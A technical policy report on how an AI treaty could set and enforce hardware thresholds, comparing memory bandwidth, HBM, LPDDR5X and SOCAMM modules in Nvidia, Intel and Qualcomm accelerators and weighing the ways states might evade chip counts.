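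A minimum TPP would sort the devices better. If a treaty counted the memory only of devices with a TPP above 4,800, the phone, the console and the Mac would drop out, while the gaming card, the Qualcomm card and the H200 would remain. Inspectors would have to apply the minimum to the card and not the chip, because each of the four chips on the Qualcomm card has a TPP of only about 1,700. However, someone could assemble many Macs without oversight and slowly run a very large model on them. This would matter little if the treaty restricted only training, because an owner would need about 280 Macs to match 16 H100s for that purpose, but it would matter much more if the treaty also restricted inference.

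The RTX 5090 is a harder case because it is both a gaming product and a capable AI processor. Tom's Hardware's *Gaming takes a backseat as Nvidia overhauls the RTX 5090* explains that the RTX PRO 5500 uses the same processor die with the same number of active cores and more memory. Whether the gaming card is a false positive therefore depends on who bought it. US rules try to settle this by the chip's intended purpose. A chip with a TPP below 4,800 is exempt from the limits on computing speed if its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centers. But buyers can use a chip for purposes other than the one it is marketed for. Nvidia sells the RTX PRO 5500 for workstations, while Nvidia's Chinese customers want it mainly to run AI models, according to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти замовили чипів Nvidia на понад $35 млрд* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report.

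A treaty could attach different duties to the different limits. For a card above 1,400 GB/s, the seller might only have to record the buyer, and owners would face inspection only once they had 38 cards. Gamers would barely notice, but the rule would depend on sellers keeping honest records and would lose track of cards that change hands privately.

### Products built to fit

Chip designers respond to published thresholds by building just below them. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the limits on computing speed, and the RTX PRO 6000D to fall within 2 GB/s of the reported limit on memory bandwidth. It also replaced its gaming card for China with a model that has 1,344 GB/s of memory bandwidth, a quarter less than the standard RTX 5090.

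The bandwidth limit changed Nvidia's product substantially. The 6000D has about a third of the H20's memory bandwidth and 29% of the H200's. A chip sold just below a limit complies with it, so the 6000D does not prove that thresholds fail. The main weakness in the American limits was that they let Nvidia cut only the H20's computing speed and keep its memory. A treaty that limits both would leave less room for this. Thresholds still need to be low enough that large numbers of compliant chips do no harm, and the bandwidth limit is much weaker in this respect.

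### Many small devices

The three million RTX PRO 5500 cards that the Chinese companies ordered would together have as much memory bandwidth as about 870,000 H200s. Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, according to IFP. Sixteen RTX PRO 5500s hold 1,344 GB, which exceeds the draft agreement's memory limit, and a data center would install thousands.

*Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia may fill only 5% to 10% of the companies' orders. Chinese customers as a whole had ordered more than six million cards, InternetUA reports, worth about $70 billion. Nvidia can fill only about 1% of that, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order*. At the reported price of about $11,400, that is some 60,000 cards. The shortage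 arose because Nvidia plans to use most of its TSMC manufacturing capacity for its next generation of data-center chips, not because of the export limit. Under a treaty that relied on a per-chip limit, the number of compliant chips sold would likewise depend on the maker's priorities unless the treaty also counted those chips or capped their number, as the January rule does for the H200.

A cluster limit works well for cards in a single room but less well when an owner spreads them out. An owner could put 37 RTX 5090s, just under the computing limit, in each of 100 buildings. Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach the draft's ban at 10^24 FLOP, so 100 such groups, with 3,700 gaming cards in all, would need about a week if they worked together perfectly. In practice they would take longer, because training requires the groups to combine their corrections to the model's weights, and ordinary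 internet connections are thousands of times slower than memory. Some training methods reduce this traffic by letting each group work alone for long periods, but they are somewhat less efficient.

Scher and colleagues' definition legally covers this arrangement because the owner has networked the chips to work together, and the ban on the training run applies wherever the chips are. But the sites would be hard to find, because each would draw no more power than a small business and could look like one. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records, unusual network traffic and informants. Hiding 100 sites and keeping their staff quiet would still be much harder than hiding one room, and the owner would have to buy thousands of cards. Sellers could be required to record those sales.

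### Moving the lines

A fixed bandwidth limit quickly becomes outdated. The memory bandwidth of Nvidia's top gaming card rose from 1,008 GB/s in 2022 to 1,792 GB/s in 2025, so the limit that BIS set in April 2025 was already below the newest card's bandwidth. A card with the same 512 data pins and GDDR7 at the standard's maximum speed would reach 3,072 GB/s, close to the H100's 3,350 GB/s. Consoles are also getting faster at machine learning. Sony says the PlayStation 5 Pro, released in 2024, performs 300 trillion 8-bit machine-learning operations a second, which gives a TPP of 2,400, about seven times that of the original PlayStation 5.

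Regulators could raise the limit whenever consumer products approach it, and Nvidia called for a change in October 2026, when it described the American curbs as "outdated". But each increase would also release AI chips that the treaty used to cover. A limit of 3,500 GB/s would no longer cover an H100. Progress in algorithms, by contrast, is a reason to lower the limits on computing over time. Scher and colleagues expect that models trained with 10^24 FLOP will be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time an agreement takes effect.

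The draft lets the parties change its thresholds after it enters into force, under an Executive Council led by the United States and China. Scheduled reviews would help governments prepare and let manufacturers know in advance when the thresholds might change. Instead of raising a threshold, the council could reduce the duties on owners of new consumer cards, requiring a sales record rather than a license. The number of devices above the threshold, and so the number of records, would grow every year, but H100s would be monitored as closely as before.

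## Accelerators designed without HBM: Rubin CPX, Crescent Island and Qualcomm's Dragonfly

US rules left Nvidia little choice but to put GDDR7 on the RTX PRO 6000D, but chipmakers have also begun to leave HBM out of AI chips for customers who can buy any type of memory. Between September 2025 and October 2026, Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm each presented a data-center accelerator that uses graphics or phone memory instead. A treaty body that counted only HBM would miss them all. How much that matters depends on how many customers buy such chips and whether anyone could train a large model with them, since the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues restricts training.

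### Why some AI work needs little bandwidth

A language model first reads the user's whole prompt (prefill), then writes its answer one token at a time (decode). In both phases, the processor multiplies each weight it uses by a number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per weight for each token.

The difference lies in how often the processor has to fetch the weights. During prefill it has the whole prompt at hand, so it can read a weight from memory once and use it for thousands of tokens. During decode each token depends on the one before, so a processor serving a single user must read the weights again for every token. If each weight takes one byte and the processor handles *n* tokens per reading, then

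bytes of bandwidth needed per operation = 1 ÷ 2*n*.

Decoding for a single user needs 500 bytes of memory bandwidth per thousand operations, far more than any accelerator supplies. Processing a 4,000-token prompt needs only 0.125 bytes per thousand operations. Operators lower the decode requirement by serving hundreds of users at once, but the chip must then keep a record of every user's conversation in memory, so memory capacity becomes the constraint.

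### Rubin CPX

Nvidia announced Rubin CPX in September 2025 as a prefill chip to work beside Rubin, its main data-center GPU for 2026. CPX was to perform up to 30 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second (30 PFLOPS) and have 128 GB of GDDR7 at about 2 TB/s. Rubin reaches 50 PFLOPS and has 288 GB of HBM4 at about 22 TB/s. CPX would have had 60% of Rubin's computing speed and less than a tenth of its memory bandwidth. Adding 144 of them to a rack of Rubins would have more than doubled the rack's computing speed but raised its memory bandwidth by only about a fifth.

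This is close to the worst case for a treaty. At 30 PFLOPS, a CPX has a TPP of 120,000. Three would exceed the draft's limit of 16 H100s, but none would appear in a count of HBM stacks.

Rubin CPX never became a regular product. Nvidia left it out of both the keynote and the roadmap at its March 2026 conference, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026). When reporters asked about the chip, Nvidia's representatives said the company was concentrating on chips from Groq, a startup whose technology it had licensed for $20 billion, according to ServeTheHome's *Decoding the Future of Inference At NVIDIA*. Nvidia has not formally canceled CPX, and Tom's Hardware thought some customers might still deploy it because they had already adapted their software.

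Groq's chips have no HBM, but the 512 MB of on-chip SRAM in each makes them very fast at decode, which CPX was badly suited for. ServeTheHome describes CPX as a decode chip, but Nvidia built it for prefill. Nvidia evidently decided that Rubin could do its own prefill and that a second chip would be more valuable for decode, where bandwidth is short.

An HBM count would also miss the Groq chips, and inspectors couldn't count SRAM shipments instead, because no memory factory supplies SRAM for them. ServeTheHome reports that Samsung, not TSMC, makes the chips. A rack of 256 performs 315 PFLOPS on 8-bit numbers, giving it the TPP of about 160 H100s. But the rack has only 128 GB of SRAM, too little for a large model, and Nvidia sells it as an addition to Rubin racks, which use HBM. Training would be even harder, because the chips would also have to store intermediate results.

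### Crescent Island

In October 2026 Intel launched its inference chip, code-named Crescent Island, as the Intel GPU D270. Killian (2026), in *Intel GPU D-Series Turns Crescent Island Into A 1.3 PFLOPS AI Beast*, lists 1.3 PFLOPS on 8-bit numbers, 1.5 TB/s of bandwidth and a power draw of 350 watts, on an air-cooled card that fits an ordinary server. Intel's own card has 160 GB of LPDDR5X, and its partners can build versions with up to 480 GB. Techzine's *Intel expands AI portfolio with Crescent Island GPU* reports that Intel planned to deliver the first units in the second half of 2026, and suggests that the company chose LPDDR5X because HBM had become scarce and expensive.

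The card's 1,280 data pins equal 20 LPDDR5X packages of the common 64-pin type, which seems to be near the practical limit for one processor. HotHardware's *Intel Crescent Island GPU Flexes 32 Xe3P Cores, 480GB LPDDR5X* points out that the memory interface appears to take up three sides of the chip in Intel's diagram. A single HBM4 stack would supply nearly twice the card's bandwidth.

Intel argues that Crescent Island doesn't need so much bandwidth. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, its engineers compared Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, with Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion weights. Kimi K2 needs about seven times as much memory to hold its weights, but the processor reads only about a quarter as much data per token, according to ServeTheHome's *Intel Crescent Island 160GB to 480GB LPDDR5X AI GPU* (2026). This is because Kimi K2 is a mixture of experts, which uses only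 a few of its many sub-networks, about 32 billion weights, for any one token. At 1.5 TB/s, the card would need about 21 milliseconds to read those weights at one byte each, so one user could get up to 47 tokens a second. A model that filled the 480 GB card and used every weight for each token would give the same user about three.

Intel also relies on speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Intel measured 2.9 to 4.9 accepted tokens per pass when the small model proposed eight. The bandwidth saving must be smaller than that for a mixture-of-experts model, because the eight guesses use different experts and the processor has to read more weights to check them. Intel's argument is still broadly sound, and it supports using cheap, high-capacity memory.

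Intel says that eight of its 160 GB cards, which together hold exactly 1,280 GB, can run models of more than a trillion parameters. The draft agreement covers clusters with more than 1,280 GB, and the eight cards have only about a third of the TPP it allows, so a server able to run some of the largest open models would not be covered. An agreement that also restricted inference would need a lower memory limit.

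### Qualcomm's Dragonfly racks

Qualcomm has the largest plans of the three. Qualcomm (2025) announced the AI200 and AI250 as inference products and now sells them under the name Dragonfly. Qualcomm's *AI200* describes a rack of 56 cards with 768 GB of LPDDR5X each, or 43 TB in total, about as much memory as 2,700 flagship phones. The rack draws 140 kilowatts and has a total memory bandwidth of 414 TB/s, or 7.4 TB/s per card.

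That is more than an H200 gets from HBM3E. Reaching it would take 109 of the LPDDR5X packages described earlier, while Crescent Island uses 20, so each card probably carries several processors. Qualcomm's older Cloud AI 100 Ultra has four. The number of processors matters because the US rules apply the 6,500 GB/s ceiling to each one.

Qualcomm does not publish the AI200's computing speed. Tony Pialis, who runs its data-center business, told investors in June 2026 that "Tokens per watt replaces FLOPS" (Qualcomm, 2026). Buyers may well prefer that measure, but a treaty body could not use it, because tokens per watt depends on the model and the software, and the draft's main limit is on operations per second. The body would have to either require manufacturers to declare the speed or test the cards itself.

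Counterpoint Research's *Qualcomm Unveils Data Center Roadmap At Investor Day 2026* (2026) says customers were already testing samples of the AI200 in June and the first deployments were due in the second half of the year. The Saudi company Humain has committed to a 200-megawatt data center with Qualcomm hardware. At 140 kilowatts per rack, it could hold at most 1,400 racks, with about 60 million GB of LPDDR5X in total, as much as in four million phones. Phone makers sell more than a billion phones a year, so even this order would barely change a count of LPDDR5X.

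Qualcomm plans to move beyond ordinary LPDDR5X. The AI250, due to reach customers as samples in mid-2027, and the AI300, due in 2028, use what it calls High Bandwidth Compute (HBC). Unlike HBM, which sits beside the processor, HBC stacks LPDDR dies directly on top of a computing die and joins them with vertical connections through the silicon. According to Qualcomm's *Inference‑first architecture built for hyperscale*, work that needs a lot of data but little arithmetic, such as decode, happens in the stack, and the main processor does the rest. Qualcomm (2026) puts the AI250's "effective" bandwidth at 133 TB/s per card, 18 times that of the AI200 and six times that of a Rubin, but does not define "effective". The figure presumably counts data that the computing die reads from the stack above it, most of which never leaves the package.

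### Bytes per operation

The table compares these chips with two of Nvidia's HBM accelerators. All speeds are in 8-bit operations, counting two 4-bit operations as one, as TPP does. The second-to-last column gives *n* from the formula above, the number of tokens that must share each read of the weights before computing speed replaces bandwidth as the limit.

| Accelerator | Memory | Bandwidth | Speed (8-bit PFLOPS) | Bytes per 1,000 operations | Tokens per reading to keep the processor busy | Time to read the whole memory |
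|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB HBM3E | 4.8 TB/s | 2.0 | 2.4 | about 200 | 29 ms |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB HBM4 | 22 TB/s | 25 | 0.9 | about 570 | 13 ms |
| Nvidia Rubin CPX | 128 GB GDDR7 | 2 TB/s | 15 | 0.13 | about 3,750 | 64 ms |
| Intel D270 (Crescent Island) | 480 GB LPDDR5X | 1.5 TB/s | 1.3 | 1.2 | about 430 | 320 ms |
| Qualcomm AI200 | 768 GB LPDDR5X | 7.4 TB/s | not published | unknown | unknown | 104 ms |
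| Qualcomm AI250 | 768 GB, HBC | 133 TB/s ("effective") | not published | unknown | unknown | 6 ms |

CPX has about a seventh of Rubin's bandwidth per operation, which suits a chip for reading long prompts but makes it poor at writing answers. Crescent Island has little bandwidth but also little computing speed, so its bandwidth per operation is slightly better than Rubin's on peak figures. However, Nvidia's peak speed for Rubin depends on hardware that compresses data, and the company gives a lower figure for training, equivalent to 17.5 PFLOPS. On that basis, Rubin's ratio is about 1.3, nearly the same as Crescent Island's.

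The ratio alone therefore cannot explain why all three companies sell these chips for inference. For CPX, it is even a reason to expect the chip to suit training, which, like prefill, uses each weight for thousands of tokens at a time. Training needs more bandwidth than prefill because it stores intermediate results, but a chip with CPX's computing speed could do a good deal of training even if it spent much of its time waiting for memory.

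The bigger obstacle is the connection between chips. A large training run splits one model across many processors, which must constantly exchange intermediate results. An H100 sends data to other GPUs at 450 GB/s. Crescent Island uses PCIe Gen5 (Mohan and Jiang, 2026, *Crescent Island*, Hot Chips slides), a standard server connection that carries about 64 GB/s in each direction. The AI200 uses the next generation of PCIe, and CPX apparently lacked NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between GPUs. In a Rubin rack, 72 chips with a combined 1,800 PFLOPS can work almost as one machine. The eight-card server that Intel describes has about 10 PFLOPS, and larger groups of cards must communicate over a data-center network.

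Commercial choices explain the rest. NAND Research's *Qualcomm AI200 & AI250* describes the AI200's design as a deliberate tradeoff that favors inference throughput and capacity over the flexibility to use one GPU for both training and inference. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction between Crescent Island and the HBM4 chips from Nvidia and AMD.

None of this would stop a government willing to waste computing power. Ten thousand Crescent Island cards have the TPP of about 6,600 H100s. If they trained as efficiently as H100s, they would reach the draft's ban at 10^24 FLOP in under two days, or in under three weeks if their slow links cut their speed by 90%. The cards would draw 3.5 megawatts, and even with servers and cooling the site would probably stay under the 10 megawatts at which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find a data center.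 The cards would contain no HBM and, at 160 GB each, only as much LPDDR5X as 100,000 phones. Inspectors would have to find them through Intel's sales records or at the factory that makes the processors.

### Would HBC count as HBM?

Whether a treaty's HBM controls would cover Qualcomm's HBC depends on how the treaty defines HBM. If the annex to the draft agreement listed JEDEC's HBM standards by name, HBC would be exempt, because its memory is LPDDR and its stack follows no HBM standard. The exemption would apply even if Qualcomm did not intend to evade the controls.

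The American definition is based on performance, and HBC seems at first to fall well inside it. To stay under 2 GB/s per square millimeter at 133 TB/s, the memory on one AI250 card would have to cover more than 66,000 square millimeters, which is larger than a sheet of A4 paper. But the rule uses the bandwidth of the packaged device, and a lawyer could argue that this counts only the data leaving the package, which HBC is designed to keep small. The rule also exempts packages whose dominant function is processing, and the die under an HBC stack does compute. A customs officer could therefore treat the package as a processor, and its computing die may be far below the TPP limits. Taiwanese traders used the same exemption to ship HBM to China attached to simple chips.

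A treaty could close both gaps by defining the memory by how it is built. BIS already does something similar in its rules for factories, which class DRAM with more than 3,000 vertical connections per die as advanced. If each connection ran at the 8.5 Gb/s of an ordinary LPDDR5X pin, a card would need about 125,000 of them to reach 133 TB/s, so an HBC stack would exceed 3,000 unless the card held more than 40 stacks. Some large DDR5 server modules also contain stacked dies connected through the silicon, but they have far fewer connections and would stay below the threshold. An inspector in a memory factory could check the number of connections from the design files.

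Writing such a rule would be easier than keeping it narrow. Qualcomm plans to offer HBC as an option on its C1000 server processor, and ServeTheHome's *Qualcomm Investor Day 2026 Data Center Announcements CPUs, AI Accelerators, and More* (2026) reports the impression that smaller versions might go into cars or personal devices. If they did, stacked memory would gain the kind of civilian market that HBM lost when graphics cards stopped using it.

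HBC could also change which companies inspectors have to watch. According to Pialis, it needs no silicon wiring layer and only standard packaging, so it would bypass the advanced packaging plants that HBM depends on. Bonding the memory to the computing die might be a new chokepoint, but Qualcomm has not said who will do it or whose DRAM HBC will use. Qualcomm's published list of supporters includes Micron, SK Hynix's American arm and Nanya, a Taiwanese DRAM maker that is not one of the three companies that dominate HBM.

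### How far the drift from HBM has gone

The case for a drift rests partly on customers. Besides Humain, Counterpoint Research names ByteDance, which is to buy large volumes of Qualcomm accelerators in versions that comply with US export limits. It also says Microsoft confirmed that it would deploy HBC in its Azure data centers, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Pialis told investors that Microsoft would do so, but in the recorded message that followed, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the design and looked forward to "building on that together" without mentioning an order or a date.

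Qualcomm expects only about $300 million of data-center revenue in 2026, some of it from networking chips, but aims for $15 billion a year by its 2029 fiscal year. Chinese companies' orders for Nvidia's GDDR7-based RTX PRO 5500 were worth more than a hundred times Qualcomm's 2026 forecast, though those buyers would presumably take HBM chips if they could get them.

Nvidia's decision to drop CPX is evidence against a shift from HBM to commodity memory, but it doesn't show a return to HBM. Nvidia had the most to gain from a cheaper companion chip and knew its customers' workloads better than anyone, yet it dropped the idea within six months. Qualcomm will also move on from ordinary LPDDR5X after one generation. Both companies wanted more bandwidth, but instead of HBM, Nvidia chose SRAM and Qualcomm chose its own stacked DRAM. Only Intel still plans to use ordinary board-mounted memory. If the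 industry continues this way, a treaty that added GDDR and LPDDR to its list would control the wrong kinds of memory, while one that counted advanced processors would cover all of these designs. The second treaty would need inspectors at more than one foundry, since Samsung makes the SRAM-based Groq chips and Intel may make its own.

HBM's position in training looks secure for now. Nvidia's Rubin and AMD's MI455X, the chips that companies are buying for large training runs, both use HBM4. The clearest sign of change would be a developer reporting that it had trained a large model on accelerators without HBM. An earlier sign would be a chipmaker adding fast links to such accelerators, which Qualcomm already plans to do. Qualcomm says the AI300, with samples due in 2028, will support UALink and ESUN, two industry standards for joining accelerators into one large machine. Its AI300 page describes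 a rack in which every accelerator can reach every other in a single hop. Qualcomm intends this for inference on very large models, but it would also remove the main obstacle that keeps today's HBM-free chips out of large training runs.

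## LPDDR5X in Nvidia's Vera Rubin servers

Crescent Island uses phone memory instead of HBM, but Vera Rubin, Nvidia's main system for training large models, uses both. Each GPU has HBM4 beside it, and the processor that manages the GPUs has a larger amount of LPDDR5X. A treaty body could therefore detect every one of these machines by counting HBM alone. It might still want to count the LPDDR5X as a second check, but to avoid counting phones too, it would need a way to tell server memory from phone memory.

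### What the CPU's memory is for

Each Vera Rubin rack holds 36 "superchips", boards that each carry two Rubin GPUs and one Vera central processor (CPU). The GPUs do the model's arithmetic, while the CPU loads data, assigns work and runs the programs that an AI agent uses. An agent that writes code, for example, has to run it and read the errors before continuing. Nvidia argues in its Vera data sheet that such steps now determine how quickly the whole system works. They also matter in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores, because slow CPUs can leave the GPUs waiting for results.

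The GPUs can also use the CPU's memory directly. A link with up to 1.8 TB/s of bandwidth connects the processors and keeps memory consistent between them, so a GPU can read data from LPDDR5X without software copying it first. Nvidia suggests storing users' conversation records or additional models there. Training software can also keep part of its data there until the GPUs need it.

The table compares LPDDR5X and HBM on one superchip. The HBM figures come from Nvidia's current specification page, which lists 19.2 TB/s per GPU, down from 22 TB/s in Nvidia's Vera Rubin data sheet of June 2026. In February, Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) reported in *Vera Rubin* that memory makers were struggling to reach the speed Nvidia wanted.

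| | HBM4 on the two GPUs | LPDDR5X as first planned | LPDDR5X after the reported cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 576 GB | 1.5 TB | 768 GB |
| Bandwidth | 38.5 TB/s | 1.2 TB/s | 1.2 TB/s, if the modules run at the same speed |
| Devices | 16 stacks | 8 modules of 192 GB | 8 modules of 96 GB |
| Time to read it all | 15 ms | about 1.3 s | about 0.6 s |
| Capacity per rack | 20.7 TB | about 55 TB | about 28 TB |

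As first planned, the LPDDR5X had more than two and a half times the capacity of the HBM but about 3% of its bandwidth. Refilling the GPUs' HBM from the LPDDR5X would take about half a second at best, while the GPUs can read all of their HBM in 15 milliseconds. The LPDDR5X therefore suits data that the GPUs need only occasionally.

### Why Nvidia chose phone memory

AMD's *A Look Ahead* (2026) explains that LPDDR runs at a lower voltage than DDR5 and is also designed to use less power when idle. This lower power use extends battery life in phones and, in an AI rack, leaves more power for the GPUs, which already use most of it. In one server of Nvidia's previous generation, the GPU modules could draw 5.6 of the 6.7 kilowatts available, according to *为什么手机内存进入英伟达机柜后，贵过HBM？*, an article on the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网.

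Estimates of the power saving vary with the comparison. Nvidia says Vera's memory has roughly twice the bandwidth of a conventional server's DDR5 at half the power, or about a quarter of the power per unit of bandwidth. Micron (2026) claims that one 128 GB LPDDR5X module uses one-third of the power of two 64 GB DDR5 modules. Both companies sell LPDDR5X hardware and chose their own baselines, but AMD, whose servers mostly use DDR5, agrees that LPDDR5X uses less power.

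LPDDR5X is less reliable than DDR5 server memory because it was developed for phones, which don't need the error correction required in a server that runs day and night. DDR5 server modules can correct errors across the whole module, and many can tolerate the failure of a chip. AMD says manufacturers are adding such features to LPDDR5X modules, but it expects the reliability gap to limit them at first to selected uses, mainly those where software can handle failures. It also expects DDR5 modules to remain standard in general-purpose servers for years. If AMD is right, most servers will not use LPDDR5X, which would make the ones that do easier to monitor.

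### The SOCAMM module

Nvidia's previous data-center CPU, Grace, had up to 480 GB of LPDDR5X fixed to its board. This kept the connections short, but a memory failure could mean replacing the entire board, and customers could not add memory later. For Vera, Nvidia adopted a removable module called the SOCAMM (small outline compression attached memory module).

A SOCAMM is a 14-by-90-millimeter strip that presses flat against contacts on the board. A DDR5 module is larger and stands upright in a slot, where it takes up space that designers could use for cooling. HotHardware's *Micron Unveils First-Ever 256GB LPDDR5X SOCAMM2 For Huge Memory Capacity Gains* describes a module with four LPDDR5X packages, each containing 16 stacked memory dies. The module also has a small chip that identifies it and reports its condition. Design & Reuse's *Rambus Advances Power-Efficient AI Infrastructure with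 Industry-Leading PMIC Designed for LPDDR6 SOCAMM2* announces a power-management chip for the next generation of modules, which will use LPDDR6.

The module has 128 data pins, twice as many as a DDR5 module. At 9.6 Gb/s per pin it moves about 154 GB/s, and the eight modules around a Vera CPU supply the 1.2 TB/s in the table. Its bandwidth density is 0.12 GB/s per square millimeter of module area, about one-sixteenth of the US threshold for HBM. The US control therefore does not cover these modules, and lowering the threshold enough to include them would also cover phone memory.

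AMD describes the earliest SOCAMMs as proprietary. The current version, SOCAMM2, follows an open standard whose electrical and mechanical requirements JEDEC set in June 2026, according to 雷峰网. JEDEC makes its standards available for download, so a company can design a compatible module without Nvidia's permission. JEDEC (2026) is also extending LPDDR6, the successor to LPDDR5X, from phones to data centers and plans an LPDDR6 version of SOCAMM2.

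For now, the three companies that dominate HBM also make the LPDDR5X modules for these servers. SK hynix (2026) began mass production of a 192 GB module in April, and Samsung and Micron were also in mass production by August. Wccftech's *SK Hynix Begins Mass Production of 192 GB SOCAMM2 Memory* (2026) reports that Nvidia will buy from all three. Nanya, a Taiwanese company that makes no HBM, may also supply chips. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Taps Taiwanese Nanya Technology’s LPDDR5X Memory For Vera Rubin Platform* cites a Taiwanese newspaper report that Nvidia has selected it. If it does become a supplier, inspectors who already monitored the three HBM makers would have to monitor Nanya too.

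### The halved configuration

On June 4, 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that most Vera Rubin systems would probably have 96 GB modules instead of 192 GB ones. When reporters asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about this the next day, he acknowledged only that memory was scarce and that Nvidia had to allocate it sensibly among its systems. The Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce reported in *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration, Highlighting Persistent LPDRAM Supply Constraints* (2026) that, under the three makers' early plans for 2027, Nvidia would receive only about 60% of the low-power DRAM it needed. TrendForce concluded that Nvidia had cut the memory per CPU to ship more CPUs, and that Nvidia's total demand had not fallen.

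If TrendForce based its estimate of Nvidia's needs on the larger modules, halving their capacity more than closes the gap, because 60% of the memory Nvidia needed would then equip 20% more CPUs than it had planned. Nvidia may also have wanted to cut costs. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halves Vera Rubin SOCAMM Capacity* (2026) cites a GF Securities estimate that the smaller modules lower the cost of a rack's LPDDR5X from about $1.2 million to $586,000.

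*Why NVIDIA Halved the Middle Memory* (Nutty, 2026) cautions that neither Nvidia nor the memory makers had confirmed the cut, but Nvidia's own documents suggest that 768 GB per CPU has become a normal configuration. The Vera data sheet lists up to 400 TB of memory for a rack of 256 CPUs, but a footnote recommends 200 TB, or about 780 GB per CPU. The Vera Rubin data sheet also lists a smaller machine whose two CPUs share 1.5 TB.

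Even with the cut, Nvidia buys a very large amount of phone memory. Wang (2026), in *Nvidia Vera CPU strains LPDDR supply as AI servers tap phone memory*, relays a Korean report, based on unnamed industry sources, that Nvidia will overtake Apple and Samsung's phone division as the world's largest buyer of LPDDR. TrendForce forecasts that AI servers could become a larger market for low-power DRAM than all smartphones combined between 2028 and 2030. The Korean forecast is easier to believe because it only requires Nvidia to buy more than any single phone maker, whereas TrendForce's requires AI servers to use more than the entire phone industry.

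Nvidia's plans for future racks make both forecasts more plausible. 雷峰网 cites a Bank of America estimate that the rack for Rubin Ultra, the next version of the GPU, will hold 216 TB of LPDDR5X, the same amount as 18,000 iPhone 17 Pros. By that estimate, the LPDDR5X would cost about $2.8 million, more than the rack's HBM.

Even if AI servers used more LPDDR5X than phones, it would not be a specialized AI product like HBM. If they took half of all LPDDR, the other half would still go into phones, laptops and cars. A treaty body would have to track a very large civilian trade to find the memory going into AI servers.

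### Registering the modules

A treaty body could avoid tracking most of that trade by registering SOCAMMs rather than the chips. The 90-millimeter modules are too big for phones, and their shape makes them easy to recognize. A 100-megawatt site of the size Nvidia describes, with 40,000 Rubin GPUs in superchips, would contain 160,000 modules. They would hold up to 30 million GB of LPDDR5X, as much as 2.5 million iPhone 17 Pros, but inspectors would have to account only for the modules.

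Each maker could read every module's identification chip at the end of the production line and record the module's serial number, capacity and buyer. The server assembler would report which board received each module, and the data center would report replacements. Makers would have to protect the identification data against tampering, perhaps with a cryptographic signature, or an evader could give two modules the same number.

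The records would also help check the HBM count. A superchip needs 16 HBM stacks and 8 SOCAMMs, so if a company declared 1,000 superchips but received 12,000 SOCAMMs, inspectors would ask where the other 4,000 went. A discrepancy of even eight SOCAMMs could matter, because a single superchip's two GPUs have the computing power of about 18 H100s, which exceeds the draft agreement's threshold for a covered cluster.

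In practice the numbers would rarely match so closely. Nvidia also sells racks that contain only Vera CPUs. Each holds 2,048 modules, about as many as seven Vera Rubin racks combined, but no GPUs or HBM. Companies can use these racks to run agents, process data or support reinforcement learning, and a buyer could claim that missing modules had gone into one. Conversely, Nvidia sells an eight-GPU Rubin board that works with conventional CPUs, whose memory could be ordinary DDR5, so a hidden cluster built from those boards might need no SOCAMMs. AMD plans to use the modules with its own server CPU in 2027, which would add more buyers.

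Removable memory is also harder to account for than soldered memory. With Grace, inspectors could count boards and know that the LPDDR5X was still attached. An operator can move a SOCAMM from a declared server to another server, and every data center will keep spares. Customers who receive 96 GB modules now may later replace them with larger ones and sell the originals. A register would have to record capacity as well as quantity, since Nvidia's cut halved the memory in a superchip without changing the number of modules.

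### Bare chips

A register of modules doesn't cover the LPDDR5X packages themselves, which an evader could use. The chips on a SOCAMM are very similar to those in phones. They belong to the same memory family, use the same signaling and run at speeds the LPDDR5X standard allows. SK hynix describes the module as a server adaptation of low-power memory previously used mainly in phones.

Server and phone packages differ most clearly in capacity. Each package on Micron's 256 GB module holds 64 GB, twice as much as the largest phone package. If the smaller modules also carry four packages, each package holds 48 GB on a 192 GB module and 24 GB on a 96 GB module. Nvidia's cut thus moved the package capacity of its main server product back into the phone range. Micron's smallest SOCAMM, at 48 GB, would need 12 GB packages, each with as much memory as an iPhone 17 Pro.

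Prices also suggest that SOCAMMs and phone LPDDR5X are closely related. According to 雷峰网, SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia paid about $8 per GB for SOCAMMs in the first quarter of 2026, when phone LPDDR5X cost $6 to $7. The difference covers the module's other parts and a longer development and approval process.

An evader who had obtained undeclared superchips without memory modules could make modules by soldering ordinary LPDDR5X packages onto boards. Vera has 1,024 memory data pins, so the simplest layout would use 16 packages with 64 data pins each. With the largest phone packages, the CPU would have 512 GB of memory at about 1.1 TB/s. That is more capacity than Grace had and two-thirds of the capacity of Vera's reduced configuration. The evader would need an engineering team to make the modules work reliably, but could buy the packages in quantities too small for a distributor to notice.

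A treaty could require registration of loose packages above 32 GB, which no current phone uses. This would cover the parts for the largest modules with little burden on the phone industry, but the evader's 16 packages would remain below the limit. Registering smaller packages too would mean counting phone memory.

A shortage of LPDDR5X would hurt an evader only moderately. Nvidia is willing to ship half the planned amount, which implies that the GPUs remain useful with less. The loss is greater for inference with very long prompts. Micron projected from its own tests that a CPU with 2 TB instead of 1.5 TB would cut the delay before a model's first word from 0.28 to 0.12 seconds, with 16 users and prompts of 500,000 tokens. A government training a model in secret would care less about such delays.

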